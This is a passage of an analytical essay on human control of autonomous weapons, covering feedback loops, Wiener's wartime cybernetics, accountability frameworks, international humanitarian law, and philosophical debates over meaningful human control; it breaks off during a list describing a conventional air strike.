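# Human oversight of autonomous weapons: feedback control and accountability

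## What autonomous weapons, feedback loops and accountability are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are old and simple, such as the contact mine, while others combine radar, cameras and software. People set the aims of these weapons, launch them, monitor them and investigate afterwards. The dispute is over whether this involvement gives them control. One view is that the system extends the reach and speed of a person's decisions, and that the person is accountable for the result, as with any other weapon. The other view is that a person still formally authorizes the weapon's use but no longer controls what it does.

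The two camps partly agree. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premise that someone who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not substantively control the weapon. The United States has made much the same point to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The US delegation said that an operator who reflexively approves a system's recommendations exercises little if any judgement. But it added, in a statement quoted at length in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), that automation can also be a way of putting human judgement into effect. The central question is whether a weapon's design and settings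 can carry out a commander's judgement. If they can, a distant strike may still be the commander's own act; otherwise, the commander is there mostly to take the blame. "Meaningful human control", a phrase in use since 2013, is the demand that human control over attacks be substantial and not merely formal.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons by how they work. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure signals such as heat, light, movement, shape or weight. The weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. The user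 therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Mines fit it, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find a target), the close-in guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, and the active protection systems that similarly defend armoured vehicles. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. It also sees these practices loosening as militaries use the weapons against more types of target and in more situations.

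Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if it selects a target and uses force against it without human intervention. This excludes many systems that people loosely call autonomous. Navigating by itself does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, nor does locking on to a target that a person has already picked make a missile one.

Official definitions are similar. Firlej and Taeihagh report that the US Department of Defense's definition also depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. The GGE's working draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, uses the verbs "identify, select, and engage", and delegates added a clarification that a weapon is not excluded just because a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Delegates kept revising the passage in 2026. According to a UN transcript, the September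 session heard an explanation that, under the revised text, a system still counts if a person specifies only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. A weapon can therefore be autonomous by definition even when a human sets its goals, but how much control this gives the human remains an open question.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The ICRC treats these tools separately from autonomous weapons, and the legal difference is clear enough because a human must choose whether to act on the recommendation before a strike. In practice, the difference can be small. The same target-recognition software could either show targets to a person or trigger a weapon directly, and the person may approve whatever it shows. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow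 a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it. When automation bias shapes approvals, the system still counts as decision support, but the approval step provides little human control.

### How a feedback loop works

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system measures the result of its action, compares it with a goal and corrects its next action. A household thermostat is the standard example. Someone sets the goal, say 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the goal and turns the heating on or off. Then the sensor measures again. In 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name "cybernetics" to the study of such control and communication in machines and living things.

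A little algebra shows what a loop does to the different people who might want to influence it. Call the goal r and the output y. Let d be a disturbance, meaning anything that pushes on the output from outside, such as an open window in the thermostat's case. K is the strength of correction, or how hard the system acts for each unit of difference between goal and output. In the simplest case, once everything has settled, the output is the correction plus the disturbance:

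y = K·(r − y) + d

Collecting the y terms on one side gives

y = (K·r + d) / (1 + K)

With K = 9, this becomes y = 0.9r + 0.1d. Raising the goal by ten units raises the output by nine, while a disturbance of ten units, with the goal unchanged, moves the output by one. In a stronger loop, with K = 99, the output moves by 99 per cent of any change in the goal and 1 per cent of any disturbance. With K = 0 there is no loop, and the output moves by the full amount of the disturbance.

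The loop makes the output follow the goal, r, and suppresses anything else that pushes on the output. That is its purpose when the push is a draught or a crosswind. But if an operator notices late that the output is heading somewhere bad and pushes against it, the formula includes that push in d, and the loop cancels nine tenths of the correction. Both sides of the dispute can find support in this, because the loop faithfully carries out the decision of the person who chose r, while a person who intervenes later has access to the controls but very little effect.

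The operator's influence depends on where they intervene in the loop, though. If they can change r, the loop drives the output toward the new value, while switching the correction off sets K to zero. The formula also assumes a perfect sensor. If the sensor reads ten units too high, the output in the K = 9 case settles nine units too low, because the loop corrects for the false reading as strongly as it would for a real error.

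This illustration does not model any weapon. It leaves out time, whereas real control systems respond with delays and can become unstable. Also, a strike on the wrong vehicle cannot be undone, whereas an overheated room will cool down again.

Feedback and weapon autonomy are also different properties. A homing missile uses feedback to correct its course continuously, but by the ICRC's test it is not autonomous if a person picked the target. A contact mine is autonomous by the same test, though it has almost no feedback because it senses, compares and acts only once before it is destroyed. The weapons at the centre of the current debate tend to have both properties, since they search, compare, strike and search again.

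### In, on and off the loop

Three labels describe a person's role in such a cycle. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the engagement. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person overrides it. With a human *off* the loop (many writers say "out of"), the person can neither approve nor override an attack after launch.

The labels are handy but mean little until the loop is specified. An article in Providence, a magazine on ethics and foreign policy, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates the best path to intercept it. The human is out of the loop if the loop covers only the missile's steering,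 but in it if the loop covers the whole attack, including the pilot's decision to fire. The weapon is the same in both cases, so an official who promises "a human in the loop" has not made a definite commitment.

The same writer also objects that the phrase implies starting with the machine's task and then finding a place for the person, when the order should be reversed. This seems less damaging than the ambiguity, because someone who starts with the person's task may still need words for whether anyone can stop the weapon. More precise description can fix the ambiguity.

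A single label for a weapon's autonomy can hide which tasks depend on a person, so one remedy is to assess each stage of the cycle separately. Military writers often divide the cycle into observe, orient, decide and act, and Firlej and Taeihagh describe how autonomy can be measured by a weapon's dependence on humans at each stage. They also separate a weapon's functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person does the targeting. By their account, the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun is nearly the opposite, because its motion detectors make the targeting autonomous while its other functions are not.

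Feedback loops differ in time scale as well as function, and both differences matter. The engagement loop is the fast cycle of sensing, deciding and striking within one attack. In the slower review loop, records and investigations of past attacks lead to changes in rules, designs, training or personnel. A person may have no part in the engagement loop but still take part in the review loop. For example, an investigator who reads the logs a month after a strike cannot stop that strike, but may change what the next commander is allowed to launch. People who claim that humans "remain in control" often confuse the two loops, which offer very different protection to those at risk of attack.

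### Accountability, blame and liability

Accountability belongs in the review loop. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed this definition with the European Union in mind, and writers on autonomous weapons have since borrowed it.

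The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from prison or a fine to a ruined reputation. A body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and leaves parliament to act on it. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

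Accountability therefore requires more than transparency. A defence ministry that publishes footage of its strikes is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular forum can question it. A weapon's data log may give that forum evidence, but a person must still explain the conduct behind it. Control is related to accountability but distinct from it, because orders and regulations direct conduct beforehand, while accountability examines it afterwards. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that people need control in order to account for their actions. They also argue that the engineer's idea of control, a feedback loop that closes the gap between output and goal, is badly suited to cases where a human must remain accountable for an intelligent system. The formula above supports their argument, since it includes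 the goal but not the person who must explain it.

A person can be accountable without being blameworthy. Accountability requires only that they owe an explanation, which may clear them, while blame requires that they did wrong without justification or excuse. A commander whose strike kills civilians owes an account of it even if the strike was lawful and careful. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a duty to pay, under rules that often, but not always, depend on fault. *Does Accountability Require Agency?* (2026), a commentary on work by Fleisher and colleagues, discusses a framework under which a rule can name a role holder who must face sanctions after a harm, even if they did everything that anybody could reasonably expect. Fleisher and colleagues do require the role holder to have some connection to what happened.

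For blame itself, Verdiesen and colleagues take three conditions from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel:

- Capacity: the agent is able to act responsibly, which is to say that it is a moral agent.
- Causal link: an act or omission of the agent connects it to the outcome.
- Wrongdoing: there is a reasonable suspicion that the agent did something wrong or could have prevented it, and the agent must then show, by giving an account, that it is not to blame.

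Meeting all three conditions is enough to call someone to account, since the last requires only a suspicion. Whether they can then be blamed depends on what they can say in reply, and the classic excuses are ignorance and compulsion.

When a weapon strikes the wrong target, the weapon itself fails the capacity condition. States and campaigners largely agree on this, and Stop Killer Robots, in its *Box V* statement (2026), welcomed language in the GGE's draft to the effect that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The commander who activated the weapon easily meets the first two conditions, but may plead ignorance, since nobody could have known which object would trigger the strike. The strength of that excuse depends on what the commander should have found out before launch. An accountability gap exists when a wrongful harm occurs and nobody can fittingly be called to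 answer for it.

### The three duties in attack

A forum judges attacks in war mainly by international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which imposes three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify targets, minimise incidental harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

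These duties bind people, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC interprets the rules as a whole as requiring human judgement about the particular context. It gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while it is being used this way, and a target profile based on shape cannot distinguish it from a similar truck nearby that may be carrying families away from the fighting.

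States broadly accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what limits it places on their design and use. This is difficult partly because the user must judge distinction and proportionality when activating the weapon, before knowing the time, place or target of its strikes. After launch, the duty of precaution still requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once its unlawfulness becomes apparent. They can do this for a weapon in flight only if someone can still change its goal or switch it off.

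## How wartime cybernetics made the human operator part of the weapon

In 1940 an anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, and nobody could redirect it on the way, so a gunner had to aim where the aircraft would be. That September, with German raids on Britain at their peak, Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and spent the next few years on a machine to calculate where to aim. The engineer Julian Bigelow joined him in January 1941 to build the circuits. Their "anti-aircraft predictor" never got past the prototype stage, but the way they modelled the enemy pilot and their own gunner became a foundation of cybernetics. Some critics of autonomous weapons think this model still shapes what militaries expect of an operator.

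### The anti-aircraft predictor

The historian of science Peter Galison explains the gunner's problem in an interview, Najafi and Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003). An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers two kilometres while the shell is in the air, so a shot at its present position misses. Extending its course in a straight line also fails if the pilot weaves from side to side. Wiener's idea was that the weaving has a pattern, and that a machine could learn it:

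1. Radar followed the aircraft and supplied its successive positions.
2. The machine began with no data and built up a statistical description of how this aircraft, on this run, had moved over the last several tens of seconds.
3. From that description it estimated where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived.
4. The gun aimed at that point, with an allowance for the delays of the gun and its crew.

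A simplified version of the mathematics shows why the length of the shell's flight mattered so much. Let x be the aircraft's present distance from its average course, and let ρ(τ) be the correlation between that distance and the distance τ seconds later. If the present distance is the only information available, the best linear estimate of the later one is

x̂(t + τ) = ρ(τ) · x(t)

and it removes a share ρ(τ)² of the variance, a standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose the correlation shrinks by a tenth every second. Two seconds ahead it is 0.81, and the estimate removes about 66 per cent of the variance. Ten seconds ahead it removes 12 per cent, and twenty seconds ahead about 1.5 per cent, at which point the gunner might as well fire at the average course. These numbers are invented, and Wiener's method used the whole recent track rather than a single reading, but his machine hit the same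 kind of limit. By Galison's account it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead.

The gunners could not see or question the pilot. An aircraft might rock from left to right every two seconds because of an unstable airframe, a clumsy pilot or gusts of wind, but the cause made no difference to aiming. Wiener therefore treated pilot and aircraft together as one servomechanism, a feedback device such as a self-guided torpedo. According to KubeDojo's *The Cybernetics Movement*, Bigelow's laboratory version of 1941 had a control stick made sluggish to imitate the lag in a human pilot's reactions. Data from one pilot were not much help in predicting how another would fly.

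Wiener then applied the same analysis to his own side. A gunner takes time to convert a decision into a command, and the gun then takes time to turn. To aim well, the designer needs to know the total time from the order to the shell's arrival, but not which part of the delay is psychological and which is mechanical. As Galison points out, Wiener could have asked the gunner what he was thinking, but the method gave him no reason to. The method has no bearing on whether the gunner ought to fire, though it seems unobjectionable as a way of aiming a gun.

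Officials who saw the machine found its ability to predict a few seconds ahead uncanny, but it had no practical use in the war. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Wiener turned against all military research. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement* quotes his January 1947 letter to the Atlantic Monthly, in which he wrote that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He later refused grants from the US Department of Defense.

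### Purpose as feedback towards a goal

By then he had helped turn the predictor into a general theory. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth defined purpose without referring to anything in a mind. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as "directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal was an end state that puts the object into a "definite correlation", in time or place, with another object or event. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback.

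Galison gives the example of someone crossing a room towards a narrow door. An observer sees the person make small corrections and concludes that they intend to go through the door. For Wiener, the intention was nothing more than those corrections. On this view, a sailor who says that a torpedo is "trying to get me" is speaking literally, whether the torpedo contains a man or a magnetic sensor.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition excludes nothing. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a definite correlation with an event, and so does a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by. He added that attaching a lead weight to a roulette wheel, a clear example of a purposeless machine, would make it purposeful. Wiener and a colleague accepted the point about the wheel but called it passive, unlike guided missiles and predictors,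 which they considered active. They also insisted that humans, as objects of scientific enquiry, do not differ from machines.

That reply deals with the brick, which corrects nothing as it falls, but not with differences in what attackers know, which matter after an attack. If two commanders send identical weapons to identical coordinates, one believing that the building there is an arsenal and the other knowing that it is a school, an observer who judges by behaviour alone will find the same purpose in both. Yet the duties of distinction and proportionality depend on what an attacker knew and expected. Wiener left out mental states because he had no access to the pilot's, but a court or superior questioning a commander asks about them.

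### Wiener's warning of 1960

Wiener's later doubts were about speed and understanding. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore step in and change its policy whenever they like. His counter-example was a program that learns to play draughts. A simple draughts program gives fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to match the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

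Norbert Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything a machine like this did. But they might understand it only after the machine had finished, when criticism no longer helps, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop.

Wiener also applied the theory of feedback to the human operator. People correct their actions by feedback, so the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who cannot tell that it is going wrong. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because no signals come back about the position of the limbs. Under the feedback formula given earlier, a late push achieves little against a strong loop even when the operator knows which way to push, and the operator Wiener described may not know that.

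Wiener thought war made this worse because nobody could train a machine on enough real experience, since that many push-button wars would probably wipe out humanity first. The programmers would have to rely on war games, and if a game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

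Wiener concluded that if an action is too fast and too irrevocable for people to interfere, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". For a weapon, this means that a commander must foresee, before launch, where the target profile might not match the lawful targets. This condition is very demanding, but if a commander could meet it, say over a stretch of open sea with no civilian traffic, Wiener's argument would not rule out the launch.

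### The charge that machine logic erodes judgement

Galison is most interested in how Wiener moved from describing the enemy pilot to describing the gunner. He identifies three pictures of the enemy in the Second World War: the subhuman of racist propaganda, the anonymous inhabitants of a city far below a bomber, and Wiener's cold, calculating opponent, whose moves a machine could model. He thinks the third has been the most enduring, partly because people who see the enemy this way come to see themselves the same way. Once Wiener had described the enemy as a servomechanism, he described his own side in the same terms. Galison sees a similar pattern in American city planning. After analysts who had identified critical points in German industry for bombing visited the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they began to ask what an atomic bomb would do to Pittsburgh, and helped to start a policy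 of dispersing American cities. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and fear of nuclear attack could explain the dispersal policy without cybernetics. However, the gunner's case is well documented and is the relevant one for weapons.

In *Human–machine autonomies*, Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber (2016) trace ideas of autonomy from early cybernetics to modern robotics. They see automation as a product of particular practices, which people can change, rather than as an inevitable advance. Elsewhere, Suchman takes up the feminist theorist Karen Barad's idea that a thing does not have agency by itself. On this view, autonomy belongs to a whole arrangement of sensors, software, staff, screens and orders. The same target-recognition program can be used where an analyst has an hour and three other sources of information, or where the analyst has a few seconds to decide whether to press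 a button.

This approach is useful because it directs attention to things an army can change, such as the time allowed for each decision. But if agency belongs to the whole arrangement, everyone in it can blame somebody else. Suchman and Weber clearly don't want that result, since they stress that international humanitarian law requires human accountability for killing. However, a relational account of agency doesn't by itself establish who should be held accountable.

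The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes the most direct use of Wiener. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), she rejects the "instrumentalist" view that a weapon is a neutral tool and its user is always in charge. She instead describes operator and machine as a "cognitive assemblage", the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's term for a network in which people and technical systems affect one another's decisions. As the processing becomes faster and more complex, the interface increasingly directs what the operator attends to. Schwarz argues that this leaves less room for moral agency, because the operator has less time, knows less about how the result came about, and comes to reason in the machine's terms of speed and optimisation. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, she calls the outcome a "de-skilled moral agent".

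One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme to help the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software presents a list of "objects of interest", and the operator chooses from it. The software does not determine whether any of them is hostile. A human is in this loop by any ordinary definition, but the software chooses the options, and the purpose of the programme is to shorten the time for considering them.

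Schwarz identifies a real pressure, but the argument is theoretical and Schwarz does not measure how often operators give way. Some filtering is also unavoidable. A crew looking through smoke with an ordinary gunsight also sees only part of the battlefield, and probably a worse selection of it. Damaging evidence against ATLAS would need to show that crews who use it stop noticing what is not on the list.

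### Heller's reply and the rejoinder

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an unrealistic soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Psychologists have shown over decades that people are not like this, least of all when they are exhausted and afraid. Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

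Heller also denies that such weapons take the decision to kill away from people. A weapon might have the rule "fire if the camera image matches the database with a probability above 95 per cent, otherwise keep searching". A person chooses that rule and the kinds of target in the database, so when the weapon fires, a person has decided to kill. The person doesn't know which individual target will match, but Heller points out that this is nothing new. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came close enough. Soldiers have also long fired into areas where they only suspect an enemy.

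Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that no criticism they know of depends on soldiers being good. They argue that the law of war does not fit machines, because people designed it around human capacities and failings, and a machine has no conception of the value of a life. They accuse Heller of the opposite of the mistake he finds in his opponents, saying he "unduly technologizes the human" by treating a soldier as a faulty processor in need of "debiasing". This repeats the old complaint about Wiener's gunner. They also reject the precedents, because the torpedo and the mine target a narrow class of object, while the AI systems that worry critics use much broader criteria, and because a soldier who fires at a suspected position at least understands what killing someone means.

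Their empirical objections seem stronger to an outsider than their philosophical ones. They cite the cybernetician Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, and ask Heller to compare soldiers with weapons as they exist. On Project Maven, an American targeting programme, they cite a report of people authorising as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They also examine Heller's evidence for machine perception. One figure, 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, came from a company's own material. Another, "nearly 95%" certainty in identifying weapons, came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels.

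Even if that last figure held in a war zone, most alarms could still be false if few people were armed. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about armed and unarmed people alike, and that 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed. It will flag nine or ten of the armed people and about 50 of the unarmed, so roughly five alarms in six will be false. Heller's list of human biases includes neglect of base rates.

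In his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) concedes that people should distrust corporate claims and restates his position as a test. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. He expects weapons to pass fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. He argues that critics who would refuse a weapon even if it passed are accepting additional civilian deaths. Schwarz and Renic doubt that the weapons will ever pass, and they hold that judging people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness makes no sense, but neither answer gives a civilian a reason to prefer the more dangerous attacker.

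Heller also applies the phrase "machine logic" to the law of war itself, arguing that the law already relies on simple distinctions that soldiers can apply by sight. A uniform makes someone a target whatever they privately intend, and a soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag. He is right about much of the law, but not all of it. The status of the requisitioned civilian truck in the Red Cross's example depends on how people are using it at that moment, and Heller himself accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

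In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) suggest that even strict compliance with the law could put autonomous weapons at odds with the humanitarian ethos behind it. A human soldier may spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill. Heller doubts that such mercy makes war more humane overall, given that soldiers also feel anger and fear, though neither side has figures on this.

The comparison between soldier and machine also leaves out most of Schwarz's original concern. Marta Bo, another of Heller's critics, observed that militaries mostly combine people with AI instead of substituting one for the other. Heller responds that we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust the weapon and out of it if we can. That principle is hard to fault, but someone has to know whether the weapon can be trusted before it fires, and Wiener expected people to learn this too late.

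### Whether the origin of an idea counts against its use

Some critics make the wartime origins of cybernetics part of their criticism. Science for the People's *Killing in the Name of Precision*, for example, sets out to trace drone warfare to cybernetics. Galison is more careful. He rejects both the notion that an idea can be completely separated from its first setting and the notion that it carries its whole past with it. The Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps, he notes, and wearing one does not endorse the camps. But he warns that people who adopt cybernetics also take on a military way of organising things and a particular concept of the enemy.

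The military origins of cybernetics are less clear-cut than the case against it requires. The account that it grew out of the anti-aircraft predictor comes largely from Wiener himself, in the introduction to his 1948 book, and engineers were building self-guided torpedoes without his theory. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the same ideas to study how societies work. Wiener's 1960 warning, which critics now cite against autonomous weapons, is also a cybernetic argument.

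The history is more useful as a guide to where a design may be weak. Wiener and Bigelow left out what the pilot was thinking because they only needed to predict where his aircraft would be. A modern weapon may inherit that omission in a task where intent matters, such as distinguishing a fighter who is running to a new position from one who is running to surrender. If tests show that the weapon can make this distinction, its origins do no harm, but an inability to make it would be a good reason to keep the weapon off the battlefield regardless of those origins.

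## Control exercised by setting goals and limits before launch

Wiener thought that people who cannot interfere with a machine should be sure of the purpose they put into it. Several philosophers and military theorists now argue that commanders can often be sure enough. On their view, a commander who chooses the type of target, the area and the time has made the important decision, and the weapon carries out that decision even if nobody can recall the weapon. This argument depends on an account of control that applies even when no human is in or on the loop.

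### Tracking and tracing

Most later writers start from the account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which adapts John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them from helping a stranger in the street fails the first test, and someone acting on brainwashing fails the second. The theory does not imply that responsibility disappears when a machine becomes part of the process, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both tests to people and machines together.

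They call their version of the first test *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. It must also be true that the system would respond correctly if the circumstances were different. If there were children at the target, the system would register them, and if their presence changed the commander's reasons for attacking, the system would behave differently. A good record doesn't establish this. They cite an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

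The relevant reasons can be those of designers or legislators as well as the operator's, and they can be bad reasons. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack still has control of it and is to blame.

The second test is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for its behaviour. The choice that makes someone responsible can come long before the harm, as when a driver decides to get drunk. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system will have no time to reflect in an emergency, so they have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. The designers must make that check possible.

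Tracing can fail even when an organisation has all the knowledge it needs. Suppose the programmers know exactly where a weapon goes wrong but assume the commander will handle the moral questions, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap here, because no single person both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use.

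They thought the weapons of 2018 would fail the tracking test if armies let them start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, but that future weapons might pass if militaries restricted them to suitable operations. They also allowed designers to meet the test by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may be under control on a road without them.

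### Wood's thermostat

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends weapons that are off the loop, and he thinks tracking is too strict a requirement for control. His counter-example is an office thermostat set to 72°F (about 22°C). A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason to turn up the heating, yet its owner plainly controls it.

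Wood describes a smarter thermostat to answer the possible objection that a thermostat is merely automatic. This one estimates how warm its owner feels and learns to allow for clothing and sunshine, and the owner can change its settings only early in the morning. On the day of the meeting, the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. In Wood's view, the owner had control all along and failed in a duty, perhaps just by forgetting.

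He also appeals to the law, which does not require a weapon to track reasons or adapt to new moral information, because it places duties on people. He adds that if control required a weapon to respond to everything that matters, a rifleman would lose control of his bullet in a gust of wind.

The thermostat example is a weaker objection to tracking than Wood suggests. If the owner had remembered the colleague that morning, he would have chosen another setting and the room would have been warm. So the system did follow its owner's reasons as they stood when he set it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system with serious blind spots can be under control, as their case of the deliberately unlawful attack shows. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Wood requires only that the machine's behaviour depend on what the user decided beforehand, whereas tracking also requires it to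 respond to facts that change while it is running. The difference amounts to a second or so for a bullet, but it is most of the problem for a weapon that searches for hours.

Wood also seems to use two standards of control. He writes that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and exercises it criminally. Later he says that deploying a system is not enough for control, and that users must understand the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Nearly everyone who launches a weapon meets the first standard, so it helps assign blame but does not protect the people the weapon might hit. The second standard is more useful, and the rest of his argument depends on it.

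### Limits on area, time and target

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. He thinks meaningful control belongs in the policy loop. This is close to Heller's argument that whoever chooses the firing rule has decided to kill. Much the same view appears in a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not speak for the organisation.

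The user can limit what the weapon might do in several ways, some of them crude. A drone carrying a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The user can also choose a time and place where civilians are unlikely to be, and program the weapon to deactivate itself after an hour.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that senses radar reflections, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A competent user therefore keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers have stopped work but tanks are still in the field. The user can require all the sensors to indicate a tank before the weapon strikes, but on soft ground, where a tank causes little vibration, it may make sense to switch the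 seismic sensor off. The user can also load a list of markings that identify what the weapon must not strike.

Suppose a commander sends such a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14. Wood argues that it hits each armoured vehicle because the commander willed it. If it destroys a bulldozer despite the precautions, the commander is, in his view, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians could be inside. The soldier controls the grenade, though not exactly whom its fragments hit.

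Wood directs this argument against Human Rights Watch and Article 36, a British disarmament group, which have called for human control over "individual attacks". He calls this a ban in disguise, since it would prohibit anti-missile and active protection systems that few people object to. He also points out that "attack" in the law of war can mean a larger operation rather than a single strike. He still rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, and he says that a weapon under control may be unlawful or wrong to use.

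Wood finally distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. A system extends the user's will if the user decides what should happen and understands the machine well enough to bring it about. With a will-offloading system, the user adopts the machine's judgement in place of their own. His typical example of offloading is decision-support software, because its recommendation comes first and influences what the person thinks afterwards. He therefore reverses the usual ranking and argues that a weapon nobody can recall may be under more human control than a program that only gives advice. He grants, however, that good design and training can reduce the harm such a program does to the user's own judgement.

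The distinction is helpful, but it describes ways of using a machine better than kinds of machine. A planner could take the search area and target profile from a decision-support program, accept both within seconds, and launch a weapon that nobody can recall. By Wood's test, the planner has offloaded the decision before launch. Wood sensibly says that people who deploy autonomous weapons must consider the full context in advance, but nothing about the weapon makes them do so.

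### Control spread over an organisation

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Merel Ekelhof (2019) looks for control in how militaries already work. Her main case is a conventional air strike on a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under cloud. Umbrello (2021) summarises the case step by step in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*.

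Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast. Then come six stages:

1. Find: the pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, whose position is already in the navigation system.
2. Fix: the pilot relies on the onboard systems and the earlier vetting to confirm the target, usually without seeing it.
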